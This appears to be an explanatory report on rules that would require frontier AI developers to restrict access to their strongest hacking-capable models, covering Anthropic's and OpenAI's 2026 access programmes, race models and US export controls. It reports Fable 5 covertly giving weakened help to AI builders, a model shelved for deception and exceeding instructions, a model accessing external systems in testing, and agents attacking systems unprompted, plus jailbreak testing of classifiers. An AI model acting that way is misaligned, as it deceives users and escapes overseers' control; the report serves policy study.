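# Rules that would require every frontier AI developer to restrict access to its most capable models

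## What restricting access to a frontier model means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The companies that train these models, called frontier developers, have usually sold access to anyone willing to pay. In 2026 some of them stopped doing so for their strongest models, which had become so good at breaking into computer systems that the developers feared criminals and hostile states might misuse them. Each company decided this for itself and set its own terms. The proposed rules would instead legally require every frontier developer to restrict access to its most capable models.

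### Models, computing power and weights

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers called parameters or weights. In training, software feeds the model text and other data in small pieces called tokens and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the data better. The usual measure of the computing required is the total number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOPs). For models of the common design, engineers estimate about six operations per parameter per token, of which two run the model on the token and roughly four work out how the weights should change. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOPs.

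Lawmakers like to use the total amount of computing that goes into training a model, because a developer can calculate it before training starts and because more computing has generally produced more capable models. Common legal thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOPs). The measure is crude, though. Two models trained with the same amount of computing can differ greatly in ability, and the total doesn't directly measure whether a model can design a virus or break into a bank's computer systems.

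How far a developer can restrict a model depends on where the weights are. Most frontier models run on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Users send requests over the internet and get back answers, but they never receive the weights. The developer can check who the user is, screen each request, keep records, close an account or switch the model off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machines, so the developer loses all of these controls. Users can also retrain the model to stop it refusing requests. Unlike other forms of release, publishing the weights cannot be reversed, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

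### Degrees of restriction

The strictest form of restriction is to keep a model for internal use, so that only the developer's own staff may work with it, including on building the next model. OpenAI delayed the release of a model called Astra in the summer of 2026 after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

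A developer can loosen the restriction by letting in a few vetted partners, usually organisations it selects itself. It can go further by taking applications and giving users who prove their identity and purpose functions that it blocks for everyone else, such as writing an exploit, which is code that turns a software flaw into a working attack. It can open access further still by releasing a public version that any customer can use, with filters that block dangerous requests or pass them to a weaker model.

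Staged release concerns when people get access, and a developer can combine it with any of these arrangements. The developer opens the model to one group, watches for misuse, and then admits the next group or offers the next function. The model Anthropic announced in April 2026 went through most of these degrees of restriction within a few months.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had trained Claude Mythos Preview and would not put it on general sale. Instead, it gave access to members of a new programme for defending software. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also said that over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software would have access. Fortune (2026) put this second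 group at roughly 40, so the programme began with about 50 members. They were to use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in open-source code.

Anthropic said it restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at hacking. In a few weeks the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic attributed these results to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning. A developer can therefore hardly leave the hacking ability out of such a model without also losing the programming ability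 that customers pay for, so it has to control who uses the model and for what.

Anthropic had an interest in describing its product as extraordinarily powerful, so outside testing is more useful here than the company's own account. The UK government's AI Security Institute published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Its main test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from the first reconnaissance to a complete takeover, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, a type of task that no model could complete before April 2025.

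These tests were easier than a real attack in important ways. The institute had given the model access to the network and told it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended systems once an attacker had a way in, but it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones. A newer version did better within weeks. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which the April version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10. The second simulation models what The Decoder calls an "industrial control system", the kind of equipment that runs plants and utilities.

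On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. The first members had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic also predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. If so, restricting access to the model could only allow time for repairs. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

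One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched two products built on a single underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, while existing Glasswing members received Claude Mythos 5, which has some of the safeguards lifted. The difference is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that inspect what users ask of Fable 5. If a request concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival model, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user receives a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously, so they also catch harmless questions, and reported that they are triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

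The evidence that the classifiers would withstand attacks was decent but incomplete. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. However, the UK institute made progress towards one in a brief first test, and Anthropic accepted that it probably could not rule such methods out. It aimed to make them slow and difficult enough that it could catch them in use. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that the company released the model because it had greater confidence in the safeguards. The release also came just over a week after the company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Whatever its motives, Anthropic itself decided when its safeguards were good enough to release Fable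 5.

Anthropic also decided what to restrict. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Fable 5 at first gave deliberately weakened help to people building advanced AI, without telling them. After developers and researchers objected loudly, Anthropic changed the system so that it openly refuses such requests or hands them to a weaker model. This kind of restriction is harder to defend on safety grounds alone, since the people it hinders include Anthropic's competitors.

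A US export-control directive stopped access to both models for a time that summer, and Anthropic restored it after the government lifted the controls. In August the company added another form of access, which it explained in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Anthropic argued that the risk is greatest when a user can talk to the model directly and steer it, so it let business customers run Mythos 5 inside a scanning tool that returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs but gives them no way to ask for an attack. In October it opened a three-tier programme in which security teams apply for the level of access their work requires, and moved the Glasswing members into one of the tiers.

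By November 2026 the Fable and Mythos lines had both reached version 5.2, and access to them still differed. Any paying customer can use Fable 5.2. Flagged questions about hacking normally go to Opus 4.8 and those about biology to a newer model, Opus 5, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model but is open only to vetted security and life-science organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. These successors replaced Mythos Preview, which never had a general release.

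### OpenAI's access programme

OpenAI reached a similar arrangement by first selling its general models with safeguards, then relaxing the safeguards for people it had checked. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, in April 2026 individuals could verify their identity on a website to get fewer refusals, and vetted security firms and researchers could apply for a more permissive model.

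The May version of the programme had three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with an already public flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for it. For a verified defender, the same model wrote the exploit and a test server for it, but would not aim the exploit at a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI limited to a small group of defenders of critical infrastructure, would also build the tool for the live target.

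GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs, judging by the tests cited in Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). So for part of the spring, two companies had models of similar hacking ability, but one kept its model from the public while the other sold its own with filters. Public access to this level of ability therefore depended on the developer. Either decision may have been reasonable, since good filters can prevent some of the misuse that restricting access would prevent.

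In August OpenAI reorganised the programme under the name Daybreak, with two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders the general model without its usual filters, and Daybreak Red gives them a model trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the public model completed 1.5% of a set of advanced hacking requests, the Blue version 2.0% and the Red model 95.0%. Blue completed only slightly more than the public model because a hosted model has two layers of restriction. Removing the outer filters changes little on the most dangerous requests, since the model has also been trained to refuse them. Approved users accept identity checks, monitoring and legal undertakings, and from September individual users also had to log in with a physical security key.

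The newest model in the programme, GPT-6 Cyber, combines vetting with staged release. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave it to a select group of Daybreak Red customers on 5 November and planned to admit the rest over the following weeks. Researchers had used the model to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, 588 of them previously unknown. Google has also started offering vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the cyber safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out in June that this kind of restriction means AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools.

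### Restraint without a legal duty

No general law required Anthropic or OpenAI to hold back any of these models. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, reviews the rules. California requires large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but it does not forbid them to release a model that carries such risks, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. CMS concluded that release is broadly at the company's discretion. The European Union comes closer to a ban. Developers that have signed its code of practice, including Anthropic, may put a model on the EU market only after finding the risk acceptable. But developers make that assessment themselves, and CMS thought it unclear whether EU law applied to Mythos Preview at all.

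Both the practice and the idea of making it compulsory are older than these models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent paragraphs, but published only a small version, citing the danger of fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers thought the caution was excessive, and GPT-2 was weak by later standards. In July 2023 the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that such abilities then spread quickly to other actors. It called for governments to set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce compliance, possibly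 by licensing the release or even the development of frontier models. It described industry self-regulation as a useful first step that would not be enough without government intervention.

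## The argument that restrictions must bind every developer

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their strongest models in 2026 although no general law required it, so the case for a law has to explain why voluntary restraint is not enough. The usual explanation is competition. Supporters of common rules want a level playing field, a market in which every competitor faces comparable restrictions. Their argument runs as follows:

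1. Restricting access to a model costs its developer sales.
2. Several developers have, or will soon have, models of about the same ability, and customers can switch between them.
3. A developer that restricts its model alone therefore loses business to its rivals, and competition will sooner or later push it to stop.
4. A criminal needs only one capable model, so the danger to the public depends on whichever model is easiest to misuse.
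5. One developer's caution therefore protects nobody once a rival releases an equally capable model.
6. So restrictions will last, and will work, only if they bind every developer able to build such a model.

Steps 1 to 3 of the argument are commercial, and steps 4 and 5 are about protecting the public. Either part can fail without the other. A cautious developer would face no commercial problem if a government repaid it for lost sales, or if its customers were so loyal that it lost none, but criminals could still use a rival's model.

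When one developer restricts its model alone, both the cost to that developer and the protection for others vary. Keeping a model off the market costs far more than filtering a few kinds of request, which few customers may notice. Acting alone can still protect people if the cautious developer is ahead of its rivals. Mythos Preview's head start, for example, gave defenders time to repair their software. A rival's release also does less harm if the rival has good filters.

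### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, two firms each have a new model that is very good at hacking, and each must either hold it back or release it. The numbers are invented and represent how much each outcome is worth to each firm.

| | Firm B holds back | Firm B releases |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A holds back | A gets 9, B gets 9 | A gets 3, B gets 12 |
| Firm A releases | A gets 12, B gets 3 | A gets 7, B gets 7 |

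If B holds back, A gets 12 by releasing and 9 by holding back. If B releases, A gets 7 by releasing and 3 by holding back. Releasing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both release and get 7 each, although they would each get 9 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If a law forbids release, a firm will weigh the expected penalty, which is the probability of detection multiplied by the fine. An expected penalty of 3 cancels the gain from releasing alone, since 12 − 3 = 9, so a firm that expects its rival to comply has no reason to break the law. But a firm that expects its rival to release would still release too, because 7 − 3 = 4, which is more than the 3 it would get by holding back. With an expected penalty of 4, releasing brings 8 instead of 9 if the rival complies, and both choices bring 3 if it does not, so holding back is never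 worse. Above 4, holding back is better whatever the rival does.

For an expected penalty of 4, the fine must be 8 if the regulator catches half of all violations and 40 if it catches a tenth. If one unit in the table were worth $100 million, the expected penalty would have to be $400 million, far above California's current maximum fine of $1 million per violation.

The firms in this example would welcome the law, but they would oppose it if mutual release were worth 10 to each of them and mutual restraint only 8, with the other numbers unchanged. Each firm would still do better by releasing, whatever its rival did, but both would now prefer mutual release to mutual restraint, and the law would leave each of them 2 worse off. The public might still need the law, because the table leaves out the effects on everyone else, such as a hospital whose records a criminal encrypts with the help of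 one of the models. If mutual release did 20 units of damage to outsiders, the law would prevent that damage while leaving the firms 4 worse off in total.

Firms can also want joint restraint that the public does not need. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a price war, in which the companies would all earn more if they stopped undercutting each other, but their customers benefit from the lower prices. Developers' support for a rule, or their opposition to it, is therefore poor evidence of whether the public would gain from it.

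### What "comparable" restrictions means

People who call for comparable restrictions may mean that every developer should have the same duties, such as running certain tests before a release. They may mean that a restriction should apply to any model above a given level of ability, whoever built it. Or they may mean that the restrictions should cost each firm about the same.

The same duty often burdens some developers more than others. Suppose a law requires developers to check the identity of anyone who uses a model for hacking. A company that runs the model on its own servers can do this fairly cheaply, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do it at all, so the law would rule out open-weight releases. Testing and paperwork are also a greater burden for a start-up than for a large company.

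Lawmakers often respond to unequal costs by exempting smaller firms. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, Frazier (2026) writes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised the California and New York laws for covering only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden. These exemptions make costs more equal, but the same capabilities no longer trigger restrictions for every developer. If an exempt company built a model as dangerous as the leaders' models, it could release it, and the protective half of the argument would fail. That half needs a common capability trigger and the commercial half needs roughly similar costs, but identical duties don't guarantee either.

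### Models of racing and cooperation

The theory behind the argument predates today's AI systems. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much the team minds losing.

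In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all teams choose the same safety level *s*, and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount *ε*. This raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so it gains *se* each time it turns a loss into a win. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now riskier by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that figure is 1 or more.

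With two teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) and *μ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams mind losing only half as much, they take full precautions and the risk disappears. If two teams with full enmity know each other's capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, and the chance of disaster rises to two thirds.

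The model supports common rules. In its simplest version, all the teams end up equally careless, so the most capable team wins, just as it would if they were all fully careful. A minimum safety level for every team would therefore reduce the danger without changing who wins.

However, the race model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the race has a single finish and a single winner, that only the winner can cause harm, and that a disaster is equally bad for every team. AI companies in 2026 sell similar AI models at the same time and replace them every few months, so a company that falls behind in one round loses less than a team that loses the race. But a company can also profit from an AI model while strangers suffer the attacks it makes possible, so it has less reason to be careful than the teams in the race model do.

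Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, studied a two-firm table like the one above. In their version, a firm also estimates the probability *p* that its rival will cooperate, and it cooperates if doing so has the higher expected value. With the worked example's original numbers, a firm holds back only if 9*p* + 3(1 − *p*) is greater than 12*p* + 7(1 − *p*). That requires *p* to be more than 4, which is impossible, so no amount of trust is enough. Enforcement reduces the trust required, because an expected penalty *F* for releasing changes the condition to *p* > 4 − *F*. If *F* is 3.5, a firm holds back as long as it thinks its rival is more likely than not to comply.

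Besides trust, the paper lists four things that make cooperation easier: large gains from mutual cooperation, a small loss for a firm that cooperates alone, a small gain for one that cheats, and a large loss if everyone cheats. Regulation and liability can change several of these at once. The paper gives this as the most plausible explanation of why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Over time, regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them.

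Like the racing model, this analysis assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers often do better. It also treats cooperation as a yes-or-no choice that rivals can see clearly. Because it covers only a single round, it may make the problem look harder than it is, since firms that meet repeatedly can punish each other. In the worked example, a firm that releases alone gains 3 once. If its rival responds by releasing in every later round, the firm loses 2 in each of those rounds. Restraint is then worthwhile if the chance of another round is always at least 60%. The threat of retaliation works only if each firm can tell what the other is doing. Very fast progress in AI would also weaken the threat, since a firm that got far enough ahead would not need to fear it.

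### What the developers did in 2026

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company changing its safety policy because of its competitors. In 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped this promise on 24 February 2026. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), attributes the change to a "collective action problem". Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company could not commit alone to the safeguards it recommended for the whole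 industry.

The policy makes delay depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes the lead is significant. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk and it has not yet matched them. It does not promise to delay if a close competitor has weak safeguards. In the worked example, Anthropic would be promising to hold back if its rival does, but not if its rival releases.

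Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive had told Time it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This closely matches the commercial half of the argument. But the policy states that the feared situation, in which a careful developer pauses and others overtake it, had not yet arisen, so Anthropic was acting on a prediction.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition: tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, politics had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements on its own. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Binding the other developers would not by itself have solved the testing and security problems.

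The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded such pledges were worthless. Voluntary commitments are easy to revise, and Anthropic published three more versions of the policy by the end of May. Yet six weeks after withdrawing its promise to pause, the company kept Mythos Preview off general sale without waiting for anyone else. It had a lead at the time and other models to sell. Governments and the public can rely only on what a company promises, and a company may well show restraint in one case while refusing to promise it for the future.

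OpenAI's decisions that summer and autumn fit the argument less well. In early August, it delayed Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal test.

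On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking with them. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

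A leading developer gave up an important release in the middle of a race, though no law required it to. This refutes the claim that competition always prevents restraint. The sacrifice was limited, however, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models that same month, so its customers had plenty to buy. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so a company has a commercial reason to withhold it. A model that is excellent at hacking may give customers exactly what they want while harming other people, so the Astra decision is weaker evidence about models of that kind.

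In its November post *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposed common safety standards and also praised competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. According to a summary of the post, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company argued that a developer holding back alone can lose ground, and said its own pause in training and evaluation hurt it competitively.

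### Amodei's call to bind the other developers

In September, Anthropic's chief executive made the most prominent statement of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He called on developers to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and because a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. He feared that a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

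Amodei proposed three steps. First, Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to the company, and he asked governments to make other frontier developers do the same. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic did not offer to slow down on its own.

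This division is what one would expect from the worked example. A company loses few sales by admitting evaluators, so it can go first, and the evaluators can then confirm whether each developer keeps its promises. A company that slows down alone could lose its position in the market. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

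In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX had both responded favourably, but also that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A limit that applies equally to every developer can help the leading company by making it harder to overtake. Critics therefore see a risk of regulatory capture, in which rules are shaped to serve the companies they regulate.

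Support for coordination extended beyond the chief executives. Fortune reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Signing a statement commits a person to little, but so many signatures from competing firms suggest that many insiders would prefer mutual restraint to an unchecked race, as the firms do in the first version of the worked example.

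### The race to the top

Competition can also push standards up, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how he thinks it works. Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect at times with customers and the media.

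There is some evidence that one developer's caution can influence others. Within months of Anthropic's first safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and Anthropic says the principles behind these policies informed later rules in California, New York and the EU. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in phases in September, initially only to businesses, so that those businesses could fix weaknesses in their own systems. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared this with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. OpenAI may have had other reasons, but it did not respond to Anthropic's caution by releasing its strongest model to everyone at once.

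In the worked example, a reward for restraint has the same effect as a penalty for release. If holding back brings a firm better recruits and more trusting customers, and these are worth 4 to it, the firm no longer does better by releasing. Whether reputation is worth that much in reality probably depends on how much the restraint costs. Publishing a safety policy costs little, and outsiders can see whether a company has done it. A promise to stop selling or training a profitable model is much more expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its own. One company's example can also discourage others from restraint. thezvi asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

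Amodei acknowledges that the race to the bottom is "very real". He also acknowledges that a company can raise other companies' standards more effectively when it leads, but that leading speeds up the field. He defends the race to the top and also proposes legislation, arguing that good examples show what is possible and the law then makes the other companies follow.

### Why developers cannot simply agree

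Even if the leading developers all prefer mutual restraint, an agreement among them could replace government rules only if it had inspectors and penalties. In the worked example, a promise changes none of the numbers, so each firm still gains by breaking it. Askell and colleagues compare industry schemes in the US nuclear and chemical industries. The nuclear scheme is generally considered more successful, possibly because a government regulator can monitor it and impose meaningful sanctions.

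Antitrust law is a further obstacle because it limits the agreements that competitors may make with each other. US courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, without considering their benefits. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. A pact among the largest AI companies to keep their best products off the market could look very much like a cartel restricting supply, even if its purpose were safety.

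It is unclear how a court would treat such a pact, and the uncertainty discourages companies from making one. An article in Lawfare argued that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. It quoted one market-leading company as expecting to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Another Lawfare article proposed that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance placing good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, and that lawmakers create safe harbours for responsible coordination. Anthropic has also asked regulators to clarify what kinds of safety coordination the law allows.

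Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's demand for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". There is good reason to be wary, since companies allowed to discuss which products to withhold could easily move on to discussing prices and customers. Antitrust law also does not seem to deter all cooperation. In September OpenAI announced that it would develop voluntary standards with other frontier developers, with or without government support. But shared testing methods are easier to defend in court than a joint decision not to sell a product.

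Some lawmakers wanted the companies to go further without waiting for legislation. On 3 September five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They called on all frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once, negotiated jointly and open to verification by third parties. They argued that AI was advancing faster than governments could act, but they did not intend the framework to replace legislation. The statement appeared on the New York Assembly's website but was not an Assembly resolution. It contains no penalties and does not mention antitrust law, and an appeal by state legislators does not protect companies from that law.

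A federal law could avoid both difficulties. Each developer would obey the government instead of making a deal with its competitors, and the government could punish those that did not comply. But Askell and colleagues warned that AI companies can move to countries with looser rules. A US law also could not easily bind a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

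## Restrictions imposed on one company at a time in 2026

In 2026, no general US law let the government block a dangerous AI model, but President Donald Trump's administration repeatedly influenced who could use the newest models. It did so through agreements, requests and, once, a legal order.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Companies concerned | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Government testing agreements | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI | Voluntary |
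| 2 June | Executive order on reviewing models before release | Developers of models with strong hacking abilities | Voluntary |
| 12–30 June | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Binding, with penalties |
| Late June | Limited release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | Reportedly a request |
| 4 August | Framework for the reviews | Companies at a White House meeting | Voluntary |
| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies | "Morally binding" |

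Only the export controls were legally binding, and they applied to just one company. In the worked example, if a government forces firm A to hold back but leaves firm B free, A ends up with 3 and B with 12, which is the outcome a cautious firm fears most. Case-by-case restrictions can avoid this outcome only if officials treat similar models alike.

### Voluntary testing and the June executive order

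The White House first intervened informally, objecting in the spring to wider access to Mythos Preview. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI before and after their public release. CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Its older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Five leading developers therefore had agreements with the same testing body, which was fairly even treatment, but the agreements provided for evaluations, which do not by themselves stop a release.

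Some officials wanted to go further and publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", Tech Policy Press reports. The FDA must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it. But the draft order that the White House prepared in May explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. It would have let developers volunteer their models for government review for up to 90 days.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed the ceremony because he disliked "certain aspects" of the text. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). He signed a revised order on 2 June. It cut the review to 30 days, though some industry officials had pushed for 14 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*,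 2026). Industry pressure seems to have shaped the review before any model had gone through it.

The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up classified tests of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the NSA would use the tests to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model under development was covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The government's review would therefore come before the first outside users saw the model, possibly long before a general release.

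In the order, Trump argued that advanced AI makes the country stronger but raises new national security concerns, and he refused to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet published with the order, lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. A voluntary review was a compromise between security and speed. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nevertheless thought it created significant new government processes, because the government would run classified benchmarks and manage a review period before release.

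Trump also wrote that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing AI models. Officials therefore cannot use that section as the legal basis for requiring a licence, but the order leaves intact the powers that agencies hold under other laws. It also gives companies no rights that they could enforce against the government in court. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those other laws to require Anthropic to obtain a licence.

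### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after launching the two models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required the company to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any foreign person anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times carried its account in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick cited laws that let the government control civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence purposes, but he did not explain why these two models needed controls.

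Export controls normally cover goods, software and technical information that cross a border. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The rules also cover a "deemed export", in which someone shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States. Lutnick explicitly included deemed exports, so a French engineer using Fable 5 in San Francisco had to be covered by a licence, just like a customer in Paris.

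It is unsettled whether this law fits a model that customers use over the internet. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights of such a model never leave the country, so foreign users get access to an ability without possessing the technology. Officials can argue that access is what matters strategically, while many developers have argued that users should bear most of the duty to comply. The controls applied to models over which the developer still had a great deal of control, but not to open-weight models, which have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication.

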